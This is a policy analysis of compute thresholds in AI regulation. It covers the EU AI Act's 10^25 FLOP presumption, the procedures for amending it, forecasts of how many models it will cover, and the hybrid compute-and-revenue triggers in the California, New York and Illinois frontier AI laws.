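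### How far open-weight models are behind

K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, and a regulator has little control over it after release. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

The four-month estimate may be too short. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary use.

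Even seven months is a short time for a legal threshold. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, two other strong open-weight models from December 2025, each took less than half the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train. A closed model above the threshold can therefore have an open equivalent below it within the same year, whose developer has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model individually.

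### Counts of models above each threshold

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. It believed another 22 were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out. Two of the 33 were also above 10^26 FLOP. These were Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, though its estimated range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 might be a third, because Epoch lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 but its comparisons with GPT-4 suggest about 2 × 10^26.

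Epoch does not appear to have published a complete count since then. Its capability data from May 2026 adds Grok 4, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and GPT-6 Astra is very probably above both thresholds. That makes at least 37 models above 10^25 and four or five above 10^26. The real numbers are almost certainly higher, because most closed models released in 2026 have no public compute figure.

Epoch had high-precision estimates for only nine of its 33 models. It estimated compute for several of the others from their benchmark scores, using the usual relationship between compute and performance. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model, was 4.6 times too high. Overestimates like this become more likely during a plateau, when developers get better scores from the same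 compute. The method would then place some models above a threshold they never crossed. A regulator also can't use these estimates to check whether compute still tracks capability, because they are derived from that relationship.

Epoch counts several releases built on the same base as one model, which keeps the list manageable but differs from how the EU treats downstream modifiers. If Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5 is right, Cursor's stated shares imply totals of about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and 3.9 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. Both would be clearly above the EU threshold, although their base model is below it.

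### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models will have crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 103 to 306), and that 81 will have crossed 10^26 (45 to 148). They first project the compute available for all AI work, then assume developers use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent after that. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

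They also forecast how many models a threshold would cover if it moved with the largest training run. If a law covered any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, the median forecast is that it would cover between 14 and 16 new models a year, with no upward trend.

The forecast assumes that compute for AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. Kumar and Manning got this rate by averaging the 6.3-fold historical growth in training compute with another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold growth, giving the second figure three times the weight. They call this weighting subjective.

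A pause in pretraining would not necessarily invalidate that assumption, because it concerns all AI compute and the training share includes post-training. If companies moved their chips from pretraining to RL, the forecast for fixed thresholds could still hold. The forecast would be too high if total training compute stopped growing while the chips went to serving users. Training would then take about 10 percent of AI compute after one year and 2.4 percent after two, far below the 30 percent in the forecast.

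Even then, the cumulative counts would keep rising, because every new model of the same size adds to them. The table compares the median forecast with a simple plateau in which the number of models crossing each threshold stays at its 2026 level.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, forecast | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^25, plateau | 77 | 109 | 141 |
| Above 10^26, forecast | 24 | 47 | 81 |
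| Above 10^26, plateau | 24 | 41 | 58 |

The plateau lowers the 2028 total by 15 percent for the EU threshold and 28 percent for the 10^26 threshold, a smaller benefit than the stability argument suggests. Companies also withdraw old models, so a regulator would have fewer to watch at any one time than the total.

In a plateau, a threshold tied to the largest run could cover a less stable number of models than the forecast implies. The forecast of a stable 14 to 16 models a year depends on the largest run taking between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute. Suppose its share is 20 percent and its size then stops growing, while total training compute still rises 4.1-fold a year. The share falls to about 5 percent after one year and 1 percent after two. Each year there could be enough compute for about four times as many runs of that size as the year before, so the number of covered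 models could grow quickly even with an unchanged threshold.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts were within their 90 percent intervals. This is weak support because they used the same years to fit the model. Their forecast for the end of 2025 is a better test. The median forecast was 45 models above 10^25, and public estimates put the count at 36 or more. For models above 10^26, the median was 7 and the estimates are three or four. Both counts are within the forecast intervals, and undisclosed runs could account for the shortfall.

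A separate Epoch AI projection includes a case closer to a plateau. If investment levels off once the clusters under construction in 2025 are in use, Epoch expects 61 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, compared with 235 if past trends continue. But Epoch also assumes in this case that only one or two developers keep up that level of spending, and that they produce three models a year near the largest size. A plateau might instead let many more companies catch up.

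### A crowded frontier

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, published in early 2025, Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines the "pretraining frontier" as the highest level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. Caputo argues that if the leading companies cannot get past it, others will soon reach it too. The leaders would need fewer of the best training chips, so chips would become cheaper and easier to get. Researchers might leave to start their own companies. Investors who could no longer count on predictable returns from scale might spread their money over many small developers instead of backing one large one.

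This would undo much of the stability that a plateau seems to offer regulators. Caputo thinks the EU's threshold matters more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission has limited staff and needs a way to choose which models to examine. The threshold works for this while a few well-known companies build all the leading models. If there were many more developers, he would have regulators who can't follow every company follow the main sources of progress, such as a new form of RL. They could also assess similar models as a group.

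Contrary to his prediction, demand for chips did not fall, because companies found other uses for them. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But each dollar spent on chips has also bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million in chip time would cost about $3 million two years later. A threshold that small firms once could not afford to reach would gradually cover them, even if the largest run never grew again.

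Caputo also allowed that scale might become important again. Companies with a lot of compute have a strong incentive to find new ways to turn it into progress, and he named inference, synthetic data and automated research as candidates. If one of them works, the field could become concentrated around compute again, but a training threshold would count only part of the compute involved.

### If RL raises total training compute

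In the first scenario, pretraining runs stay the same size and developers keep increasing RL. Suppose a model takes 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain and its RL adds 5 percent. Ten times as much RL would bring the total to 9.0 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold of 10^25. The model would cross that threshold with about 13 times as much RL. A model pretrained with 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP would cross California's threshold after the same proportional increase. At the pace that Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors estimated for reasoning training in 2025, both models could cross their thresholds within half a year.

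The largest models remain above both thresholds. The models newly crossing them are mid-sized, including modified ones such as Composer, so the regulated group grows even though pretraining has stalled. Companies also find it harder to plan than the stability argument assumes.

The argument that the threshold becomes irrelevant is weaker in this scenario than in the others, because much of the progress requires compute that the EU counts. The threshold still misses small models distilled from larger ones and the first gains from a new method, which need little compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that doubled its total compute through RL would also remain far below the threshold, however much it improved.

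### If only inference grows

In the second scenario, total training compute also stops growing. One possible cause is a limit on the length of training runs. Longer runs produced about a third of the growth in training compute after 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expected the leading runs to reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, so this limit alone would probably slow growth without stopping it.

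New models would keep crossing 10^25 and 10^26 at about the same rate as before, and nearly all of them would come from companies that already train at that scale. A model below a threshold would stay below it however much inference its users ran. The regulator's figures would look most stable in this scenario, but they would also be most misleading because they would leave out inference compute.

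If developers gave each task ten times as much inference compute every year, Ord's rule of thumb implies that the effect would be about the same as using five times as much training compute. This would match the yearly growth in run size that it replaces. With a threefold gain in efficiency as well, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could, after one year, match a model that needed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The gains from inference would probably level off after two or three years at that pace, and much sooner on tasks where extra reasoning doesn't help.

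Ord suggests that this has already happened to some extent. He thinks OpenAI's deep research, a tool built on o3 that searches the web and writes reports, may well outperform a system with 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, even though it may itself fall below that figure. Inference can also run in many smaller data centres, whereas a large training run works best in one place. A government that watches the biggest sites for new frontier models would therefore see less of what was happening.

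### If every input stalls

The third scenario suits a fixed threshold best, provided that methods stop improving along with compute and data. Caputo thinks existing rules would mostly remain effective in such an "AI winter", because there would be few new frontiers to govern. The same models would stay above 10^25 and 10^26. A few more would join them as slower companies matched the training runs others had already completed, but these models' abilities would be familiar by then.

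The threshold would still miss any model already capable enough to matter when progress stopped, such as Kimi K2.5. It would probably miss others later, as trailing companies kept catching up. If open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, they would match the best closed models within four to seven months, perhaps with less than 10^25 FLOP. After that, the threshold would separate models by how much their developers had spent and indicate little about what the models could do.

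If chips and data stalled but methods kept improving, the calculation for the threefold yearly gain would still apply in full. A regulator therefore can't infer from flat compute figures that it is in the favourable version of this scenario, and would have to test models below the threshold to find out.

### Whether the largest compute budgets still produce the best models

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this. Ord, who did a lot to show how inference weakens training thresholds, doesn't conclude that lawmakers should abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute can use extra inference too, and he expects the most capable models to keep relying on large amounts of compute. A method that improves models below the threshold usually improves those above it too.

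The ECI scores support him. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. The companies with the most compute were still ahead nearly two years after the first reasoning models came out.

But this is evidence about companies' whole compute budgets, which also cover experiments, synthetic data and failed runs. A threshold counts the compute used to train one model, and the pattern is less reliable for individual models. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute. If a plateau leads companies to use more of their compute outside the final training run, the leading developers could remain the same while their models' training totals became less and less informative to a regulator.

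The reply also relies on the assumption that a threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning point out that choosing between a fixed threshold and one tied to the largest run depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. How much a plateau matters depends on the same question. If the main concern is new and poorly understood abilities, a threshold that covers the leading models still largely serves its purpose.

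If the concern is a particular dangerous ability, covering the leading developers gives the regulator only some time. Suppose the first model that can give real help with a biological weapon takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU's duties apply to its developer immediately. If training efficiency triples each year, a model just under the EU's 10^25 threshold could match it after about 18 months, and the lag of open-weight models suggests that four to seven months is possible. Safeguards on the first model would not restrain the second, so the regulator would have to use those months to prepare for a version that anyone can download.

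## Raising or lowering a threshold after it is law

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament or the national governments can block the change. To change California's threshold, the legislature would have to amend the statute. The procedure matters more when pretraining stalls, because the right threshold then depends on training methods that can change within months.

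### The EU procedure

Paragraph 3 of the AI Act's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when this is necessary to keep them in line with the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission makes under a power the EU's lawmakers have given it. The steps are:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
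3. Both have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Either the Parliament or the Council can stop the act by objecting. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of countries and their populations. Neither can rewrite the act, so a Parliament that preferred 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 would have to reject the Commission's number and wait for another proposal.

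If the Commission adopted an act on 15 January 2027, the new threshold would normally apply from mid-April, or from mid-July if the Parliament or the Council wanted more time. Drafting and consultation would come before adoption. The Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time, though acts already in force would stay valid. Otherwise the power lasts until August 2029 and renews for five years at a time unless either opposes the renewal.

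Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so the leading training runs grow and the threshold has to rise to stay near them. A recital in the AI Act also mentions industrial changes. Neither the article nor the recital clearly allows the Commission to raise the threshold just because its staff are overloaded. The Commission's legal case would be stronger if it could also show that the newly exempt models were no longer among the most advanced.

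### No change by December 2026

France asked for a review before the duties applied. In January 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that the French government wanted a new threshold by 2 August that year. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, Germany also wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief national governments on an update that September.

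In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating individual models. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

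The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed many parts of the AI Act that July but left Article 51 unchanged, along with Articles 52 to 55. It replaced parts of Article 97, which contains the delegated-act procedure, but kept the Commission's power over the threshold. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable.

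By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act on the threshold. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists none among its main milestones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and research automation to an advisory forum on 16 November. Such evidence could support a new threshold, but the Commission would still have to start the procedure.

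### Other ways to change a number

A threshold fixed in a statute is the most predictable for companies and usually the slowest to change. But the omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in late 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026, which is quick for EU legislation. Lawmakers hurried because some of the duties they wanted to postpone were due to start on 2 August. A delegated act would have taken at least as long if it had needed a few months of drafting and the full six months for objections.

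California's SB 53 sets the 10^26 threshold in statute, but it also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The annual review makes it harder for lawmakers to overlook an outdated number, but they don't have to follow the recommendations.

The revoked American executive order gave an agency more freedom than the EU gives the Commission, whose power is narrower and subject to a veto. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the 10^26 figure applied only until the secretary defined them. An agency with that power can replace a poor measure as well as a poorly chosen threshold. But companies are less certain what it will do, and a new government can easily reverse its decisions.

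A law could also adjust the threshold automatically. In their Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues describe a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The experts object that companies would find it hard to plan, that the formula would ignore better algorithms, and that developers could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. If one company announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and no other model with a published compute estimate would exceed it.

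To make the formula less dependent on one run, the experts suggest basing it on the overall growth trend. That would work worse in a stall. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute predicted by fivefold yearly growth would have reached 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2026, and it would keep rising even if no company trained a larger model. A threshold based on the largest actual run would at least stop rising when the runs stopped growing.

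### The proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They propose reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. They also lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could respond to a breakthrough between reviews.

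Reviewing the threshold twice a year does not fit the delegated-act procedure well. If the Parliament or the Council extends the objection period, a change the Commission adopts after one review takes effect only when the next review is due, so the Commission would be reconsidering the new threshold before seeing how it worked. The Commission could still collect evidence twice a year, but changing the threshold at most once a year would be more realistic.

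The table applies three thresholds to models with training-compute estimates. The figure for Composer 2 combines Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 with the share of compute that Cursor attributes to it.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Current 10^25 | A tenth of Grok 4's compute (5 × 10^25) | Proposed 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Below |
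| Composer 2 (2026) | 2.3 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Below |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Above |

The higher threshold would exempt GPT-4, as the experts intended. But it would also exempt GPT-5, which scored higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's capability index. Public estimates put only four or five models above 10^26, well short of the 10 to 20 that the experts want to cover, although undisclosed runs might make up the difference. The experts' forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 were very uncertain, with ranges for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 that together spanned 25 to 2,007.

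The experts' recommendation also assumed that training runs were growing faster than algorithms were improving. They wrote that the threshold might have to come down if efficiency gains overtook growth in run size. In a stall, even modest efficiency gains exceed that growth, so by the experts' reasoning a long stall would be a reason to lower the threshold.

They thought a worse problem would arise if developers kept the same base models and improved them through post-training that used little compute. Compute thresholds would then stop working as a preventive tool. They saw no sign of this in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was already a partial example, though its base model was only weeks old.

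### Whether the reasons to raise it survive a stall

One argument for raising the threshold is that the regulator has limited staff. This argument weakens if total training compute stalls, because the number of models newly covered each year stops rising. But it still holds if only pretraining stalls, because growing RL runs keep bringing mid-sized models over the threshold.

The omnibus also gives the AI Office more work by making it solely responsible for supervising many AI systems whose developers also made the underlying model. The amended Act promises the office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any money. If the office remains short of staff, it could save time by doing lighter checks on familiar models, without exempting anyone.

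Excluding older models is a good reason to raise a threshold only while newer models are larger. In a stall, old and new models can be the same size. GPT-4 and Composer 2 have nearly the same estimated training compute, though they came out three years apart, so no sensible threshold would cover one and exempt the other. The Commission could instead reduce the duties for a model after several years if its developer had stopped improving it and repeated evaluations had found little risk. Erben and colleagues would treat consistently reassuring evaluations as a reason to raise the threshold itself. Such evaluations are better evidence than a count of models, but in a stall the Commission would also need to test new models of the same size.

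Society may also adapt to models that once seemed dangerous, whether or not training runs grow. The experts suggest, for example, that other AI models could help people defend themselves. But people adapt to particular abilities, not to an amount of compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, leaving the threshold unchanged for two years lets developers stay below it while reaching capabilities that would once have required nine times the compute. Adaptation would have to outpace that change to justify raising the threshold as well.

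### Whether the reasons to lower it survive a stall

If efficiency triples each year, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two to keep covering the same capabilities. The first-year threshold would cover both R1 and Kimi K2.5. The case for lowering the threshold becomes stronger when pretraining stalls, because better methods then account for more of the progress.

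Lowering the threshold would also bring in many older and weaker models, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is why Erben and colleagues regard it as a last resort. They suggest that a lower threshold might need a cutoff date so that it applies only to newer models. Under the EU's lifecycle rule, a model pretrained in 2025 and put through a large RL run in 2027 would still count as the 2025 model. A cutoff based on the start of pretraining would exempt it, so the date should depend on the latest substantial training.

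The Commission also doesn't know how far to lower the threshold. If efficiency improves 1.8 times a year, the threshold after two years would be about 3.1 × 10^24, but if it improves 5.3 times a year, the threshold would be 3.6 × 10^23. The experts ask whether regulators could pay for their own ablation studies, which remove one training method at a time to measure its effect. Small experiments would be affordable but could miss methods that save more compute in larger models.

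Distillation, inference and the first gains from RL are another reason to think that 10^25 is too high, and they matter more when pretraining stalls. But they do little to help the Commission choose a better number, because a developer can improve a model in these ways with almost no change in its total training compute, wherever the threshold is set. The experts warn that a drastic cut would bring in many models and still not reliably identify the most capable ones.

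### Changing what counts

The Commission can also leave 10^25 in place and revise its guidelines to change which compute counts toward the total. Neither the Parliament nor the Council has a formal right to object to such a revision. In 2025 the guidelines went from consultation draft to approved text in three months. Orrick expects the guidelines to keep changing as the technology does.

Such a change can matter as much as a new threshold. If the Commission decided that RL attempts did not count, the total for the hypothetical model in the earlier EU calculation would fall from 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP to 6.96 × 10^24, which would have the same effect on its developer as raising the threshold to about 1.5 × 10^25. If the Commission decided to count the parent model's compute in distillation, a small model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could have another 4 × 10^25 added to its total, taking it from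 well below the threshold to well above it. But the small model's developer might not know the parent's compute if another company had trained the parent.

If pretraining stalls, adjusting how compute is counted is the better remedy for gains that use a lot of training compute the current rules leave out or treat unclearly. It doesn't address gains that use very little training compute, and it can't cover inference at deployment, because the Act refers to computation used for training. The Commission also couldn't easily count each RL operation as ten on the grounds that RL produces larger gains, since the Act measures the number of operations and guidelines can only interpret that measure. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to include deployment inference or give RL operations extra weight.

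Erben and colleagues warn that each counting rule encourages companies to design their training around it. They advise against excluding particular techniques, partly because chip records may not show which technique each operation served. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes a broader criticism of relying on a single quantity and describes the thresholds as a significant departure from the Act's technologically neutral approach. New counting rules would fix some of the gaps, but the thresholds would still depend on a single quantity.

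### A separate limit for post-training

A law could keep its threshold for total compute and add a lower one for post-training alone, covering any model that exceeds either. This would help most when one firm substantially changes another's model. For example, the EU's one-third test misses a firm that takes a base model past 10^25 FLOP by adding 2 × 10^24, but a post-training threshold of 10^24 would cover it.

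Setting the limit is difficult because the most efficient gains come early. Grok 4 and Composer 2.5 would exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP many times over, but both are already above the EU threshold. R1-Zero's RL took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP on one estimate and perhaps only 5 × 10^21 on another. A limit low enough to cover it on either estimate would be close to the compute used in academic experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which was at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOP on their larger model.

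The law could exclude most small experiments by applying the post-training limit only to base models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. With a limit of 10^23 FLOP, that rule would cover R1 if the higher estimate is right, and probably most commercial reasoning models built on large bases. The regulator would therefore need a light first check, such as a short set of capability tests, before imposing the full duties.

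The boundary between pretraining and post-training also needs a clear definition. Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on code before starting RL. If the law counted only RL and fine-tuning, a company could keep much of its later training out of the count by labeling it pretraining. It would be safer to count all training after the base model's first large run, whatever the developer calls it.

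The Commission may not have the power to create a limit on post-training compute. Article 51(3) lets it amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators, but the legal presumption depends on cumulative compute. The Commission might use post-training compute as an indicator when it assesses a model's capabilities. Amending the Act would be a safer way for the EU to make the limit trigger the duties automatically.

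### When the rule changes during training

Suppose a company starts training a model on 1 March 2027. It plans to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, finish at the end of July and release the model in September. It has notified the Commission and started preparing its evaluations. On 15 April the Commission adopts an act that raises the threshold to 10^26. If nobody objects or asks for more time, the new threshold applies from mid-July and the presumption of systemic risk no longer covers the model. If the Council extends the period, the old threshold still applies at release. The company therefore has to keep preparing for the full duties, and may run some tests it turns out not to need.

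Lowering the threshold is harder on a company whose model is already in training. Suppose another company started a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same day and the April act lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^24. The company would have about three months' warning before the act took effect, and at most two weeks after that to notify the Commission. It could still evaluate the finished model before release, but it could not go back and test the early checkpoints, and it might need time to improve security around the model's weights.

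The Commission could exempt any run that started before the change. That would be predictable, but it would give other companies a reason to start large runs during the objection period. Erben and colleagues estimate that a training run usually lasts two to six months, so exempt models could keep appearing for about half a year after the change and stay in use much longer. If their developers released the weights, nobody could recall them. A fairer transition would require notification and better security immediately, and a full evaluation before release.

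The experts also want regulators to help companies plan their training runs by publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, based on training compute growing four- to fivefold a year. In a stall, these forecasts would lead companies to expect a higher threshold just when the evidence might favour a lower one. The Commission could instead announce in advance what would lead it to lower the threshold, such as several models below it matching the evaluation results of models above it. The second company could then have seen the risk in March, before it started training.

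## Combining compute with revenue, cost or capability designation

Lawmakers who doubt that a compute figure alone can identify the right models can add a second condition, such as the developer's revenue, the cost of the training run or an official finding about what the model can do. Three American states have passed hybrid triggers of this sort, and the EU has a different kind.

### Requiring both conditions or accepting either

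When a law adds a second condition to a compute threshold, requiring developers to meet both can only shrink the covered group, while accepting either can only expand it.

Suppose 40 companies train general-purpose models. Ten have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, 14 have annual revenue above $500 million, and eight meet both conditions. A law that requires both conditions covers eight companies, while one that accepts either covers 16 (10 + 14 − 8).

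Requiring revenue as well as compute can spare a small firm with a large but unremarkable model. It can't bring in a model like DeepSeek-R1, which already fails the compute condition. A pretraining stall mainly causes a compute threshold to miss capable models. Adding a second required condition doesn't correct this, but the law can cover such models if meeting a different condition is enough on its own.

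A law can also set light duties for developers that meet the compute condition and heavier ones for those that meet a second condition as well, such as a revenue threshold. California, New York and Illinois all do this.

### The three state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (its term for a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer.

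New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions. New York's are in its amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and Illinois's are in SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute condition | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Fine-tuning and RL | Included | Included | Included |
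| Revenue condition for the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
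| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |

All three state laws count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts. That is clearer than the EU annex, which never mentions the attempts. But their definitions leave out synthetic data, distillation and failed runs, all of which the EU guidelines address.

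Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California and Illinois also bar developers from retaliating against staff who work on these risks and raise concerns.

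A large frontier developer has to do considerably more:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk;
- add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- in California and Illinois, give staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

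A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations therefore has to tell the public which languages the model supports, but not how it tested the model for catastrophic risk. The revenue condition also determines who can be fined under the laws' main civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

New York and Illinois go beyond California by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, failing to file costs $1,000 a day. Morrison Foerster's law-firm alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly independent audit as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. The auditor can see unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest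 in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The governor of Illinois signed the state's frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. The bill text printed before final passage gives no later date for transparency and incident reports, so those duties presumably begin in 2027 too.

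Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, wherever the company is based. The laws also share a weakness, because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is below the threshold in all three states.

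### What the revenue condition adds

The revenue condition probably exempts few developers so far, because the models with public estimates above 10^26 FLOP come from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all large businesses. It would matter more if chips became cheaper. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, the cost falls to about $21 million after three years, and without a revenue condition the full duties would then reach much smaller companies.

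Gross revenue is still an odd measure of who can create a serious risk. It includes income unrelated to AI, so a large retailer that trained a model above 10^26 would qualify immediately. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train an equally large model and remain in the lower tier for years because it had no product to sell. The definition does count affiliates' revenue, so a parent company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

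The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to JD Supra. That definition would have covered the start-up. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue figure. The amendment also cut the highest penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

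The original New York law also covered a smaller model trained on a larger one, or on its outputs, to have similar capabilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended version has no such clause. The clause would have missed even the largest of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from its own reasoning model. Training that model took less than 10^22 FLOP, or under $7,000 of chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices, whereas $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A cost threshold low enough to cover such models would also cover many student projects.

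California's legislators knew that SB 53 could miss some dangerous models. They wrote in its opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. They chose to spare small companies first and deal with such models later, which was easier to defend when capable models required large-scale training.

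### SB 1047 and the cost of training

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, used training cost as its second condition. In the version analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, a covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The developer would calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. That version also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

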